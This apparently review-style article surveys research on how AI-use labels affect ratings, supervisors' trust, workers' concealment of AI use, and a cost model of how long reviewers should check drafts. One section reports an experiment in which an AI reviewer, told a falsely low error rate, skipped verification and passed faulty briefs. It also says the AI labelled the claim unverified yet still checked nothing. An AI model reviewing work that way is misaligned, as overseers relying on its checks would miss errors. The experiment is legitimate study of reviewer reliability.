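Some engineers may have missed the AI line, and the researchers did not check whether they had. Among the reviews with optional written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the line said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not, so at least some engineers had read it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on ratings of the author's competence runs from −0.13 to +0.06 standard deviations. Butler and colleagues point out that this excludes the penalty of about 0.28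 that Gai and colleagues had found at a large Chinese technology company. If only half of the engineers noticed the line, though, a penalty of 0.26 among those who did would still fit the data. This disclosure had little effect in practice, but the result is weaker evidence of what an unmissable label would do.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code change rather than rate it, and varied whether the change was labelled as written by a human or an AI. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the label had no statistically supported effect, while more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect changes.

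A 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues did find a penalty. In it, 37 students reviewed code that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine, and they accepted code less often when it was attributed to the machine. Rahman and colleagues note that the association was small. The machine in that experiment was an automated repair program working alone, whereas the Microsoft engineers read about a person who had used AI and remained responsible for the code.

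### Why the results differ

| Study | Raters | Work | Data collected | What raters learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Online workers | Rewording, summaries, persuasion | 2024 | "AI" and "human" labels side by side | Lower for AI |
| Raj and colleagues | Online participants | Stories and poems | 2023–24 | AI or human author | Lower for AI |
| Li and colleagues | Online workers | Essays and stories | Published 2024 | Type of AI help, or nothing | Lower, mainly for AI drafts |
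| Yang and colleagues | 27 consulting managers | Slide decks | June 2023 | Use of ChatGPT, or nothing | Higher with or without ChatGPT |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 software engineers | Code | Late 2025 | AI used or not used | No detectable change |

The date of the study cannot explain why the consultants' ratings rose, because they took part while Raj and colleagues were collecting the data that showed a penalty. Date might help explain the Microsoft result, which is the most recent, but those engineers also differed from the other raters in profession and in how much they used AI.

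The kind of work probably explains part of the difference. A reader may want a poem to express somebody's experience, while code has to run, which a reviewer can test. But the penalty also extends to practical work. Online workers penalized plain news summaries, and participants in the creative-writing experiments penalized AI stories even when judging coherence and logic.

Experience with AI is a better supported explanation. The drop in ratings for AI drafts in Li and colleagues' experiment came mainly from people who knew little about ChatGPT. Butler and colleagues describe a similar pattern at the Chinese company, where the penalty on engineers who had adopted AI came from colleagues who had not. At Microsoft, 97.8 per cent of the engineers used AI to generate code. Experience may therefore reduce or remove a penalty, but it cannot explain the consultants' higher ratings, because only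 4 of the 27 managers had used ChatGPT for work.

The effect of an AI label can also depend on the other items raters see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical Airbnb host profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Zhu and colleagues always showed the human and AI labels together, which may have increased the effect they found. But raters can penalize AI work without a direct contrast. Each informed rater in Li and colleagues' experiment saw only one kind of writing, and those who saw AI drafts still marked them down.

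Pooled results suggest that AI labels carry a small average penalty, which varies widely between studies. In a meta-analysis of 31 studies of news, AI labels slightly lowered the credibility of both the message and its source. A broader meta-analysis of 440 effects, published up to 2023, covers reactions to many kinds of AI as well as to labelled content. It found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations, but the true effect in a new study would probably fall between −1.20 and +0.78, so occasional positive results are to be expected. The average was close to zero when the human alternative was not an expert, and −0.27 when the human was an expert. A company might therefore see a smaller penalty if it compares its AI tool with a trainee rather than a senior accountant.

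### Rating advice and following it

A reviewer who gives AI work a low rating may still rely on it. In *Do as AI Say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays and diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it had the AI label, while physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not. Wrong advice made the diagnoses less accurate whichever label it had.

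So although the radiologists rated AI advice lower, its mistakes still misled them. Rating advice is a separate task from reading an X-ray, and a doctor who has seen a suggested diagnosis may find it hard to look at the image as if she had not. Similarly, a manager could call an AI-drafted budget mediocre and still copy its wrong total into the company's accounts.

Readers can also know that AI wrote a political message without discounting what it says. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes the experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some messages were labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages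 changed their views about equally with either label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

In a study of 433 readers, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. Readers who relied on these impressions would have been worse at telling correct posts from false ones with the label than without it. The finding comes from short social media posts and may not apply to documents that a reviewer can check against a spreadsheet.

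Reviewers can also behave differently from how they describe themselves. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners, of whom 64.9 per cent initially trusted AI-authored code changes less than human ones and 61.1 per cent wanted more evidence before approving them. When some doubt remained, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-authored change and 19.4 per cent would block a human one. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, developers accepted or rejected changes at similar rates whether they were labelled as AI-authored or human-authored.

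The two results are compatible. The practitioners in the survey were thinking of AI-authored changes in general, which may be harder to verify, while the developers in the experiment judged the same change with only the label altered. Some practitioners may also have described how careful they think they should be, rather than how careful they are. Similarly, managers could sincerely tell their company that they are more cautious with AI-drafted budgets, yet approve the same mistakes under either label.

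## How supervisors judge a person who used AI, and why people conceal it

When an analyst submits a budget and says he used a chatbot, his manager learns something about him as well as about the budget. She may think the figures are fine and still wonder how long he worked on them. Her opinion of him can affect whether she believes his next report, what she writes in his annual review, and whether he tells her the next time he uses a chatbot.

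### An experiment on reported working time

The most direct evidence about supervisors comes from *Psychological Reactions to Subordinates' LLM Use at Work*, by Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker, in the December 2026 issue of *The Leadership Quarterly*. (LLM stands for large language model.) According to People Matters, the paper includes five economic experiments with incentives for participants and a field study of academic supervisors.

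In an experiment reported by HealthDay (2026), participants supervised workers hired to create social media posts. The supervisors knew whether each worker had done the job unaided or submitted AI-generated output, and they could either accept the worker's report of how long it took or have the time verified. They chose verification in 32 per cent of cases for unaided work and 76 per cent for AI-generated work.

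These figures measure trust in the worker's report of his time. The supervisors did not assess the posts, so the 44-percentage-point gap does not show that they thought the AI posts were worse or that they would have checked them more carefully for mistakes. A manager could doubt the hours an analyst reports and still approve his budget without checking it.

Some of the extra verification may have been reasonable. A well-written post is evidence that an unaided worker spent some time on it, but a chatbot can produce one in seconds. A supervisor might therefore want to check an AI user's hours even if she thinks AI users are as honest as anyone else. Supervisors could only accept or verify, so a modest increase in doubt could have been enough to make them verify. Their trust may therefore have fallen by less than the 44-point rise in verification.

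Meyers and colleagues also included workers who had copied from another person, and supervisors trusted these workers less than they trusted the AI users. Copying also takes very little time, so time saved cannot fully explain the supervisors' judgements. They were probably also judging how acceptable each shortcut was.

Further experiments linked lower trust to lower ratings of performance, "organizational citizenship" (what an employee contributes beyond the job description) and suitability for promotion. These links are weaker evidence than the difference in verification, because a supervisor with a poor general impression of a worker may give low ratings on every question. In that case, the loss of trust did not cause the low performance rating.

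In the field study, academic supervisors had less trust in graduate students who used language models more widely. These were real working relationships, in which supervisors knew much more about their students than whether they used AI. But the study cannot show that AI use caused the distrust, because struggling students may rely on AI more and may already have lost their supervisors' confidence.

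### What the employer's policy changes

Meyers and colleagues also compared employers that encouraged AI use, banned it or had no policy. *Lavoro* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, reports that when employers encouraged AI use, the loss of trust became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. Two other press accounts appear to disagree because each gives only part of this result. HealthDay reports that encouragement substantially reduced the loss of trust but did not eliminate it, while People Matters reports that the loss was no longer significant.

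The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement cut a penalty from 40 points to 8, with a margin of error of plus or minus 12 points. The estimate would still show a penalty, but the true figure could be zero or as high as 20. Encouragement therefore helps a good deal, but the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller penalty remains.

People who used AI faced a similar penalty whether their company had no AI policy or banned AI. This may affect many workplaces, because most companies still had no dedicated AI policy in late 2025, according to Meyers and colleagues. They doubt that all of these companies wanted their staff to avoid AI. A company might pay for a chatbot but give no guidance on when to use it, leaving each manager to decide whether an analyst who used it was being efficient or cutting corners.

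Neither the importance of the task nor the supervisor's own experience with AI consistently removed the penalty. The result for experience is surprising because, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who knew ChatGPT well contributed little to the lower ratings of AI-drafted essays and stories. Rating a text may be a different judgement from trusting its author. It may also be acceptance of AI that reduces the penalty, and acceptance often goes together with experience. Nearly all the Microsoft engineers who showed no detectable AI penalty used AI themselves, but they also worked at a company where using it was normal. If acceptance mattered most there, a clear statement that staff may use chatbots would increase trust more than giving managers practice with them.

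People also seem to judge their own AI use more leniently than other people's. SciTechDaily's *How AI's "Perfect" Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* describes a survey by Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon in which 1,100 professionals evaluated congratulatory emails described as having low, medium or high levels of AI help. They rated their own use similarly at all three levels but became more sceptical of supervisors as the level rose. When the supervisor's email had little AI help, 83 per cent considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40 to 52 per cent when it had a lot.

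The drop might be smaller for routine documents such as budgets, where sincerity matters less than in a message of congratulations. The survey also asked employees to judge their managers. If managers are as lenient about their own AI use as the employees were about theirs, a manager who drafts half her emails with a chatbot could still think less of an analyst who does the same.

### Why admitting AI use costs trust

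People other than supervisors also lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, disclosure reduced trust in the person who had used AI, such as an instructor who had used it for grading or a job applicant who had used it to write a cover letter.

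Dibia summarizes their explanation as a loss of perceived legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as a less proper way to do the job. This would help explain why an employer's encouragement makes such a difference, because the employer is telling supervisors that using AI is proper. It would also explain why the employer's silence does not help.

Trust fell even when participants already suspected that the person had used AI. This suggests that an analyst's admission would lower his manager's trust in him even if she already suspected he had used it.

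Workers seem to expect such reactions. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports research, apparently by Reif, Larrick and Soll, in which 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent, and said they would be less likely to disclose the tool. Because the dashboard is also software, a general worry about relying on software cannot explain the difference.

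In a second study, 1,215 people rated hypothetical employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. This design can separate a penalty for needing help from a penalty for getting it from AI. However, participants read only brief descriptions of the employees, and a manager who has worked with someone for years has other evidence of whether that person is lazy.

People can also express disapproval on a questionnaire without giving anything up. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, an experiment from January 2026, tested whether they would pay to act on it. Participants could spend part of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with or without a language model. On average, the 491 participants destroyed 36 per cent of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on the model. This shows that some people dislike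 AI use enough to give up money over it, but the figure is a poor guide to how a manager would treat an analyst, because the participants were judging peers and had no working relationship to protect.

However, people in offices do not always penalise someone for using AI. The engineers at the Chinese technology company did, but those at Microsoft did not to any detectable degree.

### When the software gets the credit

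A manager can trust an analyst completely and still give less credit for work done with AI. Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* retells two cases from a Business Insider report. In one, Aubrey, a healthcare analyst in New York, had worked on a project for more than a year and used the chatbot Claude for a small part of it. Her manager asked her to emphasize Claude's role in a presentation to senior leaders, then interrupted to say that she had built the project in a minute with AI. A few weeks later, her annual review included negative feedback, and the manager said the presentation had been a factor.

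The other case is Deepak, an IT worker at a large technology company, who told his managers that AI coding agents were doing his routine work. He says they began to credit AI with all his positive contributions and that this delayed an expected promotion.

These are two employees' own accounts, without their managers' side, and they cannot show how often this happens. But they describe a problem that a policy of encouraging AI use might not solve. Aubrey's manager seems to have given AI credit for Aubrey's work because he or she was enthusiastic about it. A company that is enthusiastic about its chatbot could end up with managers who readily believe an analyst's timesheet but see little reason to promote him.

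### How many people conceal their AI use

The surveys give quite different figures, partly because they ask different questions. In September 2026, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 British workers, mainly in industries where AI is likely to have a large effect, for Imperial College London. CDR's *Nejdřív se báli říct „nevím“* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of Generation Z workers, the youngest group, used AI without their employer's knowledge, compared with 18 per cent of millennials, 11 per cent of Generation X and 6 per cent of baby boomers.

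These percentages probably understate concealment among people who use AI. If they are shares of all workers, they include people with nothing to hide. For example, if 70 per cent of the youngest group used AI, the 29 per cent who reported concealing it would be about 41 per cent of the group's users. Counting all workers could also explain part of the gap between generations, if younger people use AI more. Some respondents may also have hidden their AI use from the pollster.

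A larger survey by Slack, a workplace messaging company, covered more than 17,000 employees worldwide. According to Ynetnews' *Half of employees hide their use of AI from managers*, 48 per cent preferred to keep their AI use from their managers. Some of them may never have acted on that preference, so the headline does not show that managers are unaware of half the AI use in their teams.

Fear of judgement is a common reason for concealing AI use in both surveys. In the British one, 26 per cent of the young workers worried that colleagues would think less of them for using AI, and 35 per cent themselves considered it a form of dishonesty. The employees in Slack's survey feared looking lazy or less competent, and also worried that managers would give them more work if AI saved them time. An analyst worried about extra work has a reason to keep quiet even if his manager would trust him just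 as much after finding out.

Some workers exaggerate their AI use rather than conceal it. PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* reports a survey of 1,000 full-time American employees, carried out with the workforce analytics company Visier, in which 48 per cent admitted overstating how much they used AI or how skilled they were with it. Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) describes pressure to display AI use even when it slows people down.

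People in the same office can exaggerate their use of AI and conceal it. An analyst might tell a department meeting that AI has transformed his work, because senior leaders want to hear it, but not mention the chatbot he used when he emails his budget. Reviewers therefore can't rely on what they are told about who produced a piece of work, because the person submitting it may have overstated AI's contribution or left it out.

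### Whether concealment pays

An analyst who conceals his AI use could lose more trust if he is found out than if he had disclosed it. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

A person who used AI can still expect to lose less trust by concealing it than by disclosing it. Let d be the trust he loses by disclosing, e the trust he loses if he is exposed, and q the chance of exposure. His expected loss from concealment is q × e, so concealment is the better choice whenever q × e is smaller than d. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, disclosure is better only if he would lose more than ten times as much trust by being exposed as by disclosing.

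An analyst who conceals his use of AI is unlikely to be exposed by the text alone, since most readers cannot reliably recognize AI writing. His manager may suspect him anyway, but if she is only guessing, she will suspect analysts who worked unaided just as often, so her suspicion gives him no reason to disclose. He has more to fear from solid evidence, such as a chatbot's closing offer of further help left at the bottom of the page, or his failure to answer a question about the budget.

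The risk of exposure also grows with each budget. If each one carries an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over 50 budgets is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If disclosing would lose him trust only once, at the start, openness is the better choice as long as exposure would lose him more than about 1.6 times as much trust. A permanent employee therefore has more reason to be open than a contractor who submits one report, although he may not think that far ahead when the first budget is due.

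Meyers and colleagues expect some employees to keep using AI without disclosing it, which is known as shadow AI. As more employees do this, managers can infer less from a document that doesn't disclose AI use. For example, if 40 of 100 budgets were made with AI and 30 of those are disclosed, 10 of the remaining 70 were made with AI, or 14 per cent. If only 10 are disclosed, 30 of the remaining 90 were made with AI, or 33 per cent.

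A manager who realizes this may start to doubt every unlabelled budget. Analysts who worked unaided would then lose some of the trust that supervisors in the experiment gave to unaided workers, and would have one less reason to keep working that way. If she continues to take unlabelled budgets at face value, she will apply her extra checks to the analysts who disclosed using AI and not to those who concealed it.

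## How much checking a belief about the producer calls for

A manager who hears that a chatbot drafted a budget may have good reason to check it more or less than usual. The right amount of checking depends on how likely an error is, how long errors take to find and how much damage one would do if she missed it. A simple model uses these to calculate how many minutes she should spend checking, and how much worse off she would be if her belief about the producer were mistaken.

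### A model of checking time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. He counts every cost in minutes of somebody's work and uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that the draft contains an error that matters.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
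- c is the time an escaped error costs later, often to somebody else. It is larger than R.

If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks it for V minutes will find the error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Lijo takes this formula, which describes a steady search with diminishing returns, from a 1946 US Navy report on searching. When κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63 per cent of errors in five minutes, 86 per cent in ten and 95 per cent in fifteen.

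Every error costs at least R, and one that escapes costs a further c − R. The expected cost of a review is therefore:

Total = V + qR + q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)

Checking can reduce only the last term. One more minute of checking lowers it by q(c − R)e^(−V/κ)/κ minutes, a saving that shrinks as the search goes on. The manager should stop when the saving has fallen to one minute, because after that she spends more time than she saves. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

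V = κ ln(q/q0), where q0 = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q0, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and she should sign without checking.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes (ten hours), so q0 is 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. If one AI-drafted budget in ten contains an error, q is 10 per cent and the manager should check each budget for 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12.3 minutes. After that, 0.85 per cent of the budgets she signs will still contain an error. Checking and errors together will take an expected 18.3 minutes per budget, compared with 60 if she signed them all unread.

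Now suppose she believes that only 1 per cent of the budgets contain an error. She checks each one for about 50 seconds, and 8.5 per cent go out with an error. She spends about 12 minutes less on each budget, but the total time, including later fixing the errors she missed, rises by 33.5 minutes. Researchers who measured only her checking time would conclude that trusting the AI had made her more productive.

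She would lose less time by overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten than by underestimating it by the same factor. If she thought that every budget contained an error, she would check for 23.9 minutes, and the total time lost would be only 7 minutes above the minimum.

In the model, as long as q is above q0, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets through the same number of faulty drafts per hundred reviewed, whatever that rate is. If a new version of the tool halved the error rate to 5 per cent and the manager knew it, she would check for 3.5 minutes less, and 0.85 per cent of all drafts would still be faulty ones she let through. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If the error rate stayed at 10 per cent but links from each figure to its source halved κ to 2.5 minutes, she would check for 7.9 minutes and that share would fall to 0.42 per cent.

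She also needs some evidence about q before she stops checking altogether. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 audited drafts without an error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85 per cent. The drafts would have to be of the kind she reviews. The label "prepared by our AI tool" in an email is much weaker evidence.

### What the model assumes

Lijo lists five assumptions:

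1. A draft has at most one error that matters.
2. The chance of finding it follows the formula above.
3. A repaired draft is sound.
4. The reviewer keeps the expected total of minutes as low as possible, counting the later cost of an escaped error and using her own belief about q.
5. She decides on a checking time in advance and reads the whole draft, even if she finds an error early.

The percentages here describe how many signed drafts still contain an error. They don't predict recall in an experiment that plants ten errors in one budget, because that breaks the first assumption.

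The exact numbers depend on the second assumption. Lijo also tried curves on which errors are easiest to find at the start, or become easier to find as the search goes on. On these curves, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of q, and the share of errors that escape changes with the error rate. But he proves that, for any detection curve, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer or catches more errors than one who knows it. In 11 of 12 comparisons using the alternative curves, the reviewer who underestimated the rate spent less time checking and caught fewer errors, and there was no difference in the other.

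If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, contrary to the fifth assumption, the escape rate is no longer constant but falls slightly as more drafts are faulty. It is 0.84 per cent when 2 per cent of drafts are faulty, 0.77 per cent when 10 per cent are, and 0.60 per cent when 30 per cent are. More accurate AI then leads to slightly more escaped errors.

The model also leaves out false alarms. A manager who queries a correct travel figure wastes their own time and perhaps a colleague's, so the time lost to excessive suspicion is more than 7 minutes.

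The fourth assumption is the most likely to fail in an office, because it requires the manager to treat ten hours of somebody else's time as if they were her own. Lijo cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes, but the relevant stakes are the ones the reviewer feels.

### Expecting fewer errors, or feeling less responsible for them

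Lijo's paper does not cover a reviewer who counts only part of the loss from an escaped error, but this case is easy to add. Suppose the manager counts only half of c, perhaps because she thinks whoever bought the AI tool should answer for the rest. She then checks as if c were 300 minutes. Her q0 rises to 5/290, or 1.7 per cent, so she checks for 8.8 minutes and lets through 1.7 per cent. Twice as many errors escape, even though her belief about the error rate is still correct.

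The table compares her with managers who have other beliefs. In every row, 10 per cent of the budgets contain an error, and the total includes the full 600 minutes for each missed error.

| The manager | Checking time | Budgets signed with an error | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate and feels the full cost | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 18.3 min |
| Believes the error rate is 5% | 8.9 min | 1.7% | 19.9 min |
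| Feels half the cost | 8.8 min | 1.7% | 20.0 min |
| Believes the error rate is 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 51.8 min |
| Believes every budget has an error | 23.9 min | 0.08% | 25.3 min |

The best checking time depends on q(c − R), where q is the expected error rate and c is the felt cost, so halving the error rate has almost the same effect as halving the felt cost. The manager who feels less than a tenth of the cost does not check at all.

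A label can therefore change checking in at least two ways. The words "AI tool" might change how many errors the manager expects or how responsible she feels for them. Researchers cannot tell which happened just by timing her review or counting the errors she catches. They would also have to ask her how many errors she expected and who she thinks is responsible. The managers' experiment does ask about responsibility.

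The two effects can also cancel out. If an AI label doubles the error rate the manager expects, to 20 per cent, and halves how much a missed error matters to her, she checks for 12.3 minutes, the same as without the label. An experiment that found no difference in her checking would not show that the label had no effect on her. If the company then persuaded its managers that the tool was reliable, without making them feel more responsible, they would check less.

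A label might also affect how easily she finds errors. For example, if she expects software to misread a contract but get the arithmetic right, she will look in different places. The model can't represent this because it uses a single κ for all errors.

### When the worker also decides whether to use AI

Lijo's reviewer already has a draft, whereas the workers in *Delegation and Verification under AI* choose both whether to give a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The institution cares more about success and failure than the worker does, and it counts only part of the worker's effort as a loss.

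The paper illustrates the conflict with example values. The worker gains 8 points if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12 and counts 30 per cent of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and using the AI takes no effort. A worker might spend 2 points of effort doing the task by hand.

| Choice | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
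|---|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Use AI without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Use AI and check, for a worker who is good at finding errors | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is good at finding errors will use AI and check it, which is also best for the institution. For a worker who is bad at it, checking takes more effort than it is worth, so their best choice is to use AI without checking. That worker gains 0.6 points and the institution loses 2, even though nobody in this example has misjudged the AI or fallen for automation bias.

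Small changes can switch such a worker between giving AI none of the tasks and giving it all of them, because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share given to AI. If the AI succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, using it unchecked would be worth 2.4 points to the worker, slightly less than the 2.5 from doing the task by hand. The worker would therefore work by hand, and the institution would get 6.9. Raising the AI's success rate to 65 per cent makes the worker switch to unchecked AI, and the institution's payoff falls to 4.9.

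Believing that the AI has improved is enough to cause the same switch. If its success rate is 60 per cent but a confident product name leads the worker to believe it is 65, the institution's payoff falls further, to 3.6. The paper reports that overestimating the AI generally leads to more unchecked delegation, while underestimating it keeps people working by hand and reduces gains and losses.

The switch is sharp partly because the model is simplified. When the paper adds a cost that rises with the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the switch is more gradual. Unchecked delegation also becomes less common in the model if the institution can observe checking and rewards it directly.

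The paper also shows how to estimate the model's quantities from data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician was completely right in 44.7 per cent of cases when working alone and 39.5 per cent with the AI's output available, and spent about a third less time per case with the AI. The AI alone was completely right in 36.8 per cent. The model's estimate from these figures is that the clinician detected only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. However, the difference between working alone and working with AI is only two cases, and the calculation assumes that the clinician always started from the AI's answer, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

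### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of his predictions on AI systems that review other AI systems' work. This let him set the true error rate and the stated one separately, but the results are not direct evidence about people.

Each draft was a brief with nine figures taken from three companies' quarterly reports. It contained either no error or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time in the original reports. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Looking up all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts (27/600) contained an error.

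When Lijo gave the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96 per cent of the reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, rather than increasing its checking gradually as the formula implies. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it looked up nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews, while at 10 per cent and above it checked all nine figures every time. A full check caught every planted error, so there was no constant share of errors that escaped. The formula treats a search as never quite finished, but a reviewer can finish checking a brief with nine figures. Checking a budget with 20 lines and one spreadsheet may be more like checking the brief than like the search the formula describes.

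In another part of the experiment, 30 per cent of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told some reviewers that the rate was 3 per cent. In 29 of the 40 reviews with this false rate, the model looked up nothing, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When given the true rate, the model always checked something and no errors escaped. Giving the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

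Lijo then added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but it made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labelled the 3 per cent figure as unverified but still looked nothing up.

All 16 escaped errors came from reviews in which the model never looked up a figure that would have exposed the mistake. Whenever it looked at one, it corrected the error. The false rate therefore made the model check less, without making it worse at judging what it saw. The radiologists who rated AI advice lower but still followed its mistakes had both the X-ray and the advice in front of them, so their problem was not a failure to look up the evidence.

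The experiment is a narrow test. It used one reviewing model, and the best choice could be calculated from prices in the instructions, whereas a manager has no such prices.

### Consultants and physicians

Some studies also find that people work faster but less accurately with AI. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants attempted a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5 per cent got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60 per cent were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer would take less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes.

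These consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged its error rate correctly and cared little about a wrong answer in an experiment. As Lijo acknowledges, the published data fit both explanations. Telling some participants the AI's true error rate, or raising the stakes for some of them, would help separate the two.

Physicians who check AI-drafted replies to patients have a professional reason to care about errors, although the patients in the best-known experiment were not real. For that experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in a Baltimore–Washington area hospital system. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The errors were factual inaccuracies or potentially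 harmful omissions (Epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025).

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Many physicians therefore edited a faulty draft but left the error in. An office that counts edits as evidence of careful review would have missed these failures. 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

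In the model, catching 25 to 35 per cent of errors corresponds to a search of only 0.3 to 0.4 times κ. With the values from the budget example, the physicians checked as if just over 1 per cent of drafts were faulty, when the true share was 4 in 18, or 22 per cent. But the values for a patient message may be quite different. An omission can be hard to find because nothing on the page looks wrong, which would make κ larger, and an imaginary patient cannot come to harm, which would make the felt cost smaller. The study also had no drafts labelled as a colleague's work, so we cannot tell from it whether the physicians would have caught more errors with that label.

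In real clinics, physicians seem to edit far more. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live trials clinicians used the AI drafts infrequently and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent, and the time spent fixing drafts is part of the reason. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the risk of doctors spending their energy fixing AI mistakes, and reports that adapting the AI to each physician's way of communicating reduced editing by 26 per cent. In Lijo's model, a lower R saves time on every error found and makes checking slightly more worthwhile.

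### Effort after an AI label

Unlike the studies of the consultants and physicians, *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) showed participants the same work under different labels, but it measured a different kind of effort. In early 2025, the researchers asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans that encouraged people to drink more water. Half the participants read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half read that AI marketing software had. At the end, everyone could suggest their own slogan.

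About 26 per cent did so. The AI label reduced the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 per cent of the average. (Brookings' summary of the research, *When people think AI did the creative work*, mistakenly calls this an increase at one point.) The drop was 4.4 to 4.6 points in the Netherlands and less than one point in the United States, where it was not statistically significant. The difference between the countries was not significant either, so the American result is not good evidence that the label had no effect there.

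Participants thought the AI-labelled slogans were less creative and less persuasive, and they trusted the software less to write good ones. In the checking model, a reviewer who expects worse work makes more effort, but these participants made less, so their lower expectations cannot explain the drop in effort under that model. A weaker sense of involvement seems more plausible. The label did make the task feel slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations.

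Volunteering a slogan is very different from checking a budget. The participants were not asked to find mistakes, and they would not have to answer for a weak slogan as a manager would for a wrong total. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite result. Abel and Johnson (2025) gave people the same short story with either an AI or a human label, and offered them the ending in return for a minute of typing. Those who saw the AI label typed about 19 per cent more words. This figure covers only people who chose to do the typing, and the label may have affected who did. Together, the two experiments leave open whether an AI label generally makes people work less hard.

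### When there are more drafts than time to check them

The model doesn't limit the manager's total checking time. If AI doubles the number of budgets on her desk, she may not have 12 minutes for each one. Time spent on one budget then leaves less for the others, so a minute of her checking time can be worth more than a minute of someone else's. Lijo's formula can account for this by giving her time more weight, a change that is not in his paper. If a minute of her checking time is worth two minutes of anyone else's, the best checking time falls by κ ln 2, or about 3.5 minutes, and the share of errors that escape doubles, even though her belief about the producer and her sense of responsibility stay the same.

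*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that each engineer completed. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI.

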